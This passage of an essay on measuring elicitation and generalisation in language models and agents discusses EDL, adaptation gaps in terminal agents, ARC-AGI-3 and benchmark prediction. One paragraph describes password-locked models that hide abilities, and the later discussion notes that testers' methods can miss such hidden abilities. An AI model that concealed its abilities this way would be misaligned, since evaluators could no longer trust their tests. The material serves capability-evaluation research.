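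The expected EDL can't be negative if training and test examples come from the same distribution and each training step, on average, doesn't make the model worse on new examples. Repeating the training examples many times, as in Liu and colleagues' recipe, can break the second condition. If the model starts to memorise them, its test loss may rise enough to make the EDL too low or even negative.

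The result also depends on the training procedure. A poorly chosen learning rate can make an easily elicited ability look as if it had to be taught, so comparisons between models should keep the procedure fixed. With small datasets, chance also affects the result. If the losses on single labels have a standard deviation of 0.7 bits, their sum over 32 labels has a standard deviation of about 4 bits, more than the EDL of the first model above. Averaging over several sets and orders of examples would reduce this variation.

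Training on random labels should give an EDL of about zero, because nothing in them helps with new examples. This is a useful check, but only if the model's initial predictions are well balanced. If the model begins by giving "yes" a probability of 90% when both answers are equally common, its average loss is about 1.74 bits, and training on random labels can bring that down to 1 bit just by correcting the bias. The EDL will then be positive, although the model has learned only how common each answer is.

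Learning the answer format causes a similar problem. If every training answer begins with "The answer is", the model quickly learns to predict those words, and the bits it saves on them count towards the total. EDL per example can then fall early, which looks like elicitation, and rise when the model starts to learn the task. Donoway and colleagues recommend counting the loss only on the tokens that carry the answer, or teaching the format first.

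They write that a yes-or-no label, which has at most 1 bit of entropy, can provide many bits about which rule governs the data. This claim is too strong, because it holds for a single surprising label but not on average. If only one of eight equally likely rules predicts "yes", an answer of "yes" gives the model 3 bits. But seven times out of eight the answer will be "no", which rules out only that one rule. The average is about 0.54 bits, and in general it can't exceed the entropy of the label. This doesn't affect the definition of EDL, but 32 yes-or-no labels can't be expected to supply more than 32 bits about the rule.

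A model can also have a low EDL without understanding the task, or a high one without having gained a useful skill. The smaller Qwen models trained on 29 worked solutions became better at predicting such solutions, yet their reasoning scores hardly rose or fell. Their EDL could well be positive if measured on the text of the solutions.

### Measurements in real models

*Bits That Count*, the 2026 companion study, applies the measure to language models on tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions. It reports that eliciting an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a model to perform at a comparable level. In many cases, a few bits from a single example elicited a large share of a model's best performance.

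Donoway and colleagues report the two patterns of EDL in Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and a TinyStories model with one billion. Randomly shuffling the labels reduced EDL to nearly zero.

In the most convincing result, the researchers took a task that a model had to be taught and first trained the model on a skill the task required, such as multiplication written with the usual symbols. The model then needed about 10 to 100 times less information to learn the task, and its EDL followed the pattern of elicitation. This is good evidence that EDL responds to what a model already knows, because the researchers had trained the model in the skill themselves and so knew it was present.

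The researchers also found limits on how much information an adapter such as LoRA can absorb before it falls behind full-parameter fine-tuning. The limit was about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trainable parameter in elicitation and more than 1 bit in teaching. Elicitation therefore needs more parameters for each bit, but it involves so few bits that a tiny adapter is still enough. An ability that takes 10 bits to bring out would need roughly 100 to 1,000 trainable parameters, which fits well with the finding that 10 to 100 random parameters can close up to half of the gap. Teaching a skill that takes 100,000 bits could need up to 100,000 parameters. The researchers have no theory that predicts these limits, so they may not hold for other models or tasks.

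### Why a success says more than a failure

People who test models for dangerous abilities want to know the most that someone could get a model to do. A good score after 32 examples helps them even if nobody can tell whether the examples brought out the ability or taught it, because anyone with 32 examples and a small training budget can produce the ability either way. For the score to reflect a real ability, the test items must be new to the model and impossible to solve with a shortcut like the one in the counting task.

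A model that scores poorly after 32 examples may still have the ability. The prompt may have been unclear, the learning rate wrong, or the examples unrepresentative or too few. The choice of method alone can decide the result. For example, Lampinen and colleagues' fine-tuned model almost never gave the right name for a description until they added reversed sentences to its training data.

*The Elicitation Game* (2025) notes that people have repeatedly found hidden abilities in models, sometimes long after release. To compare ways of finding them, the researchers trained language models to show certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password, then tried to bring out those abilities without it. According to their summary, fine-tuning worked best and few-shot prompting worked fairly well, but activation steering, which alters a model's internal signals directly, was ineffective.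 A tester who tried only steering would have missed abilities that the models were known to have.

Bayes' rule shows how much a failed attempt should change a tester's mind. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has an ability, and that a method brings it out 70% of the time if it is there and never otherwise. After one failure, the probability that the ability is present is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.3}{0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.5} \approx 0.23$$

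If a second method with the same success rate also fails, the probability falls to about 8%, but only if the two methods fail independently. Two kinds of fine-tuning on the same 32 unrepresentative examples would probably fail together, so the second failure would add little evidence.

The 70% in this example is invented, and testers rarely know the real figure. They can estimate it by planting an ability in a copy of the model, hiding it, and checking how often their method finds it. But a planted ability may be easier to recover than a natural one. Jain and colleagues' results suggest that training often hides an ability behind a thin wrapper, which a few steps of fine-tuning can remove, while an ability the model never learned to express might take much more. A success rate measured on planted abilities could therefore be too high, which would make testers too confident that an ability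 is absent when their method fails to find it.

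## Held-out tests for current general-purpose models and agents

T0's developers could test it on entailment as a held-out task because they had chosen its upstream datasets themselves. Few people who test current models chose the training data. A general-purpose model has usually been trained on nearly every familiar kind of task, and outsiders can't inspect its training data. To test it on something new, outsiders have to hold out something other than a kind of task.

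Many current models also work as agents. An agent takes a series of steps, such as running a command or opening a file, and sees the result of each before choosing the next. Its environment is the computer system, website or game in which it acts. A tester can hold out a whole environment or one family of problems within it, or keep the task familiar and change a condition that the agent relies on. The agent may get labelled examples, but it can also adapt by trying things out or following notes based on earlier attempts.

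### Familiar tasks under changed conditions

Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, tested whether agents that type commands into a terminal can adapt when their environment changes. Each task has a base version and a novel version with the same instructions and grading script. Only the environment differs, and the instructions don't mention the change. For example, an agent that can reliably save its work in a folder might find that the folder is read-only in the novel version. Its usual commands would fail, but it could still finish the task by restoring write access.

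To find changes that mattered, the researchers had GPT-5.5 solve the base tasks and list the assumptions behind its successful attempts. They broke one assumption at a time and kept a change only if the original reference solution failed, an adapted solution worked, and GPT-5.5 solved the novel version at least once in eight attempts. The final test sets contain 140, 118 and 87 pairs of tasks from three collections, and each model attempted every task five times.

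The adaptation gap is the success rate on base tasks minus the success rate on novel ones. It measures a loss, unlike an adaptation gain, so a small gap is good. The table shows the results on the 140 pairs from Endless Terminals, the largest set.

| Model | Base | Novel | Adaptation gap | Share of base score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 22.5 points | 23% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 32.6 | 34% |
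| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 18.0 | 19% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% | 15.1 | 17% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% | 49.2 | 63% |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% | 36.4 | 51% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% | 40.9 | 63% |

The average gap was 30.7 points on this set and 26.0 and 16.5 points on the other two. The researchers kept only changes that broke the original solution, so these figures don't estimate how often an ordinary software update would stop an agent.

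Singh and colleagues conclude that strong base performance doesn't reliably predict adaptation. GPT-5.4-mini was 5 points ahead of DeepSeek-V4-Flash on base tasks but 12 points behind on novel ones. Another reversal they cite, between GPT-OSS-120B and Grok-4.20, depends on GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning effort. The table shows its results at medium effort. At high effort it scored 84.2% on base tasks and 35.3% on novel ones, where it tied with Grok-4.20.

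Across the seven models, base scores predict novel scores well, with a correlation of 0.92 on Endless Terminals and about 0.97 on each of the other sets. They predict the size of the gap between the two scores less well, with correlations of −0.69, −0.36 and −0.08. A base score can therefore distinguish a strong agent from a weak one, but it isn't enough to choose between two agents of similar strength.

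The researchers also ran a version in which the instructions stated exactly what had changed, without explaining how to deal with it. They measured how much of the gap this closed:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{P_{\text{disclosed}} - P_{\text{novel}}}{P_{\text{base}} - P_{\text{novel}}}$$

On Endless Terminals, disclosure recovered an average of 71.7% of the gap, ranging from 59.2% to 82.1% across models. For a model with the average scores, that would mean a rise from about 53% to 75%. Most failures therefore came from failing to identify what was wrong, since the models could usually complete the task once told.

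Noticing that something was wrong was not the main difficulty. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognised the change in about 80% of their attempts. But GPT-5.5 went on to diagnose the cause in 78.5% of attempts and change its strategy in 77.5%, while Grok-4.20 did so in only 55.3% and 47.1%. The weaker models more often repeated commands that had already failed. (GPT-5.5 also did the labelling for this analysis, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.)

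Training can improve adaptation, as it did for Qwen3-8B in one study. The training used reinforcement learning, which makes a model's successful attempts more likely, on three sets of 8,000 tasks.

| Training tasks | Base | Novel | Adaptation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 7.1% | 29.2 points |
| 8,000 ordinary tasks | 56.9% | 11.1% | 45.8 |
| 4,000 ordinary tasks and changed versions of 4,000 others | 56.2% | 27.6% | 28.6 |
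| 4,000 ordinary tasks and changed versions of the same 4,000 | 59.8% | 29.5% | 30.4 |

The training sets are the same size, so the improvement on novel tasks can't come from more data. The gap is misleading on its own because it is almost the same for the untrained model and the models trained on changed tasks, although the trained models solved about four times as many novel tasks.

The test tasks were new, but the same pipeline produced the changes used in training and testing, so the model had practised on similar changes. On TB-Lite, a collection that was not used for training, success on novel tasks rose from 2.7% after ordinary training to only 5.0% at best.

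### Written procedures with one family left out

An agent can also adapt through written instructions, without changes to its weights. In *EvoMoSkill*, Feng, Tang and colleagues (2026) had a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, analyse an agent's failed attempts and write short guides called skills. One skill applies to every task, and others to particular families of tasks. The system tests each revision on training tasks and keeps it only if it helps enough and does little harm elsewhere.

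One benchmark, ALFWorld, is a text simulation of household chores. Skills were learned from 90 training tasks, and 24 more tasks were used for validation. On 134 test tasks, Qwen3.5-4B scored 32.1% without the skills and 88.1% with them, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.6% without them and 95.5% with them.

The researchers then repeated the process with one of ALFWorld's six task families left out of training, either the tasks that involve two objects or those that involve looking at an object. The table shows how many tasks in the left-out family each model solved with and without training on that family.

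| Family | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3.5-4B | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two objects (17 tasks) | 12, then 9 | 17, then 14 | 17, then 15 |
| Looking (18 tasks) | 18, then 16 | 16, then 13 | 18, then 18 |

No model's score fell by more than three tasks, but three out of 17 is 18 percentage points. Over all six comparisons, successes fell from 98 out of 105 (93%) to 85 (81%). Each family has too few tasks to show whether the true loss is closer to 5 points or 20.

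There is also no score without skills for each family, so the gain from adaptation is unknown. For Claude Opus 4.6 it may be close to zero, since the model solved about 81% of the test tasks unaided. The evidence of a gain is stronger for Qwen3.5-4B, which solved 43 of the 134 tasks without skills. With skills learned from other families, it solved 27 of the 35 tasks in the two left-out families. If the skills made no difference, 27 of its original 43 successes were among those 35 tasks and only 16 were among the other 99, which is possible but unlikely.

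The transfer is probably fairly near. Every family uses the same simulated homes and commands, and advice such as keeping track of places already searched should help with most of them. Of the three levels of holding out, this test is closer to a held-out dataset than to a held-out task.

GPT-5.6 Sol may have put its own knowledge of household tasks into the skills, so the result doesn't show what the smaller models could have learned from their failures alone. When GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a single guide for each benchmark and never revised it, scores fell in 11 of 25 comparisons and rose in nine.

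### Environments left out of fine-tuning

In *ATLAS*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on records of expert agents working in ten environments, including ALFWorld, an online shop and several games. They then tested it in those ten and in four held-out environments: Academic and Sheet, which require the agent to use software tools; Jericho, a set of text adventures; and PDDL, a set of planning games.

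Another experiment tested whether an agent should imitate everything the expert did. In one version, GPT-4o selected up to 30% of the steps as critical, such as making a plan or correcting a mistake, and only those counted towards the training loss.

| Fine-tuning | Ten training environments | Academic | Sheet | Jericho | PDDL | Average of the four held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 40.0 | 37.3 | 19.2 | 12.2 | 27.2 |
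| All steps | 60.5 | 75.0 | 42.8 | 15.2 | 11.7 | 36.2 |
| Critical steps only | 65.9 | 70.0 | 49.4 | 18.2 | 15.8 | 38.4 |

Training on all the steps raised the average by 33 points in the training environments and by 9 points in the held-out ones. Nearly all of the held-out gain comes from the Academic environment, without which the average rises only from 22.9 to 23.2. All the published scores on Academic are multiples of 5, which suggests that it has only 20 tasks, so the main evidence for transfer may be seven extra successes.

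Academic was also somewhat familiar, because training included three other tool environments from the same earlier benchmark as Academic and Sheet. Training also included several text-based games, but both fine-tuned versions did slightly worse on Jericho than the original model. Practice therefore seems to have carried over more to similar tools than to a new game.

Choosing the critical steps clearly helped in the training environments, where a random 30% of the steps gave 59.9. In the held-out environments, the random steps gave 38.0, almost the same as the critical ones. The held-out results therefore don't support the idea that this choice improves generalisation, though they suggest that an agent can learn as much from a fraction of the expert's steps as from all of them.

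### Games with no instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests agents on grid-based puzzle games that are all new to them. The agent gets no instructions and is not told the objective, so it has to work out how to play and what the goal is by acting (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The organisers keep 110 of the 135 games out of public release.

The score rewards quick learning as well as success. *Schema* (2026) gives the formula for a game with L levels, of which the agent completes the first k:

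$$\text{score} = \min\left(\sum_{i \le k} w_i,\ \sum_{i \le k} w_i c_i\right), \qquad w_i = \frac{2i}{L(L+1)}, \qquad c_i = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h_i^2}{a_i^2}\right)$$

Here w is the weight of a level, which is larger for later levels, and c is the credit for completing it. The credit depends on a, the number of actions the agent took, and h, the number taken by people playing for the first time. An agent that takes twice as many actions as these people earns a quarter of the credit.

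Current models can learn the ARC-AGI-3 games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored up to 99.9% on the 55 games that the organisers reserve for their own evaluations. The model used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% by December.

Those scores depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to its environment and determines what it can remember. GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% with a harness that carried forward only the notes it saved. At the same reasoning effort, it scored 98.6% with a harness that preserved its earlier reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect with the older GPT-5.6 Sol. A low score in a new environment may therefore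 mean that the agent kept losing what it had learned.

A test's format can also be an obstacle. *DiG-bench* (2026) includes five text games that mimic the logic of five ARC-AGI-3 games as closely as possible, and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every level of the text versions. The copies weren't exact, because some of the original puzzles are inherently spatial, but the result suggests that some apparent failures to learn new rules may come from difficulty reading the grid.

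### Predicting 112 scores from 16 questions

Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, found that many benchmarks add less information than they would if each were a new test of generalisation. They collected answers from 65 models to 109,564 questions, covering 163 tasks from 27 datasets. They could predict a model's scores on 112 other tasks from its answers to just 16 questions, with an average error of less than 7 points.

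Their method builds on item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams. In its simplest form, the probability that model m answers question x correctly is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_x(\theta_m - \delta_x)}}$$

where θ is the model's ability, δ is the question's difficulty, and α is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The researchers used a version with one general ability and a few more specific ones. They estimated the properties of every question from the answers of 55 models, then gave one of the remaining ten models a question, updated their estimate of its abilities, and chose the next question to be as informative as possible.

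The predictions are better than an error of 7 points suggests. Each score came from 128 questions, and at 60% accuracy, chance alone would make such a score differ from the model's true accuracy by about 3.5 points on average.

But these tasks were held out only for the model under test. The method used the other 55 models' answers to the same questions, so it couldn't predict scores on a benchmark that no model had been tested on. The researchers also split the tasks at random, and many of the 163 come from the same dataset, so a model might answer questions on one MMLU-Pro subject and have its score predicted on another. Most of the tasks are short, and the main analysis left out reasoning models, so the finding may not extend to agents.

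Even with these limits, the tasks evidently have a lot in common, since a single factor explains almost 70% of the variation in the results. If results on 16 old questions predict most of the results on a new benchmark, a high score on the new benchmark is weak evidence that a model can handle something new.

This could happen even if the tasks require different skills, because larger models with more training tend to do better at everything, and the 65 models ranged from 0.5 billion parameters to leading commercial systems. Among models of similar strength, 16 questions may predict much less, just as base scores did not show whether GPT-5.4-mini or DeepSeek-V4-Flash would do better on changed tasks.

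To find benchmarks that measure something new, testers could also predict each model's score from older tests and look for large, repeatable errors. Such errors might reflect a distinct ability, but an unusual answer format or contamination in some models could also cause them.

### What carries over from the 32-example test

Keeping the amount of data equal is still a useful rule when researchers control the training set, as with the three sets of 8,000 tasks, but it is harder to apply when an agent gathers its own information. An agent that reads the error log may learn more in one step than another learns by repeating a failed command ten times. A tester can give both agents the same number of steps or the same budget, and treat what each agent finds out as part of the result.

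The amount of test-time training affects scores even when the examples are fixed. In *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC*, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2026) trained two small models about 20 times as much on the same ARC puzzle examples. Scores rose in every comparison, with median gains of 6.1 and 5.4 points.

Repeated attempts are at least as important for agents, since one early mistake can ruin a long attempt. But repeating the same task five times is not a substitute for testing five different tasks. Chen and colleagues have a sample of four for a claim about new environments, and Feng and colleagues have a sample of two for a claim about new families.

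For an agent, the equivalent of the zero-shot baseline is the same agent in the same harness, without the extra training or notes. Comparison with this baseline revealed the decline on Jericho. ARC-AGI-3 has no obvious equivalent, because the agent starts learning with its first action. The closest would be a run in which, after each level, the harness erases everything the agent has learned.

For agents, 32 examples is not a fixed amount of data, because one attempt can take a few steps or several hundred. Agent tests also may not separate the examples from the test items. In ARC-AGI-3, every action an agent takes to explore counts against its score, whereas studying the examples in a 32-shot test does not lower the final score.
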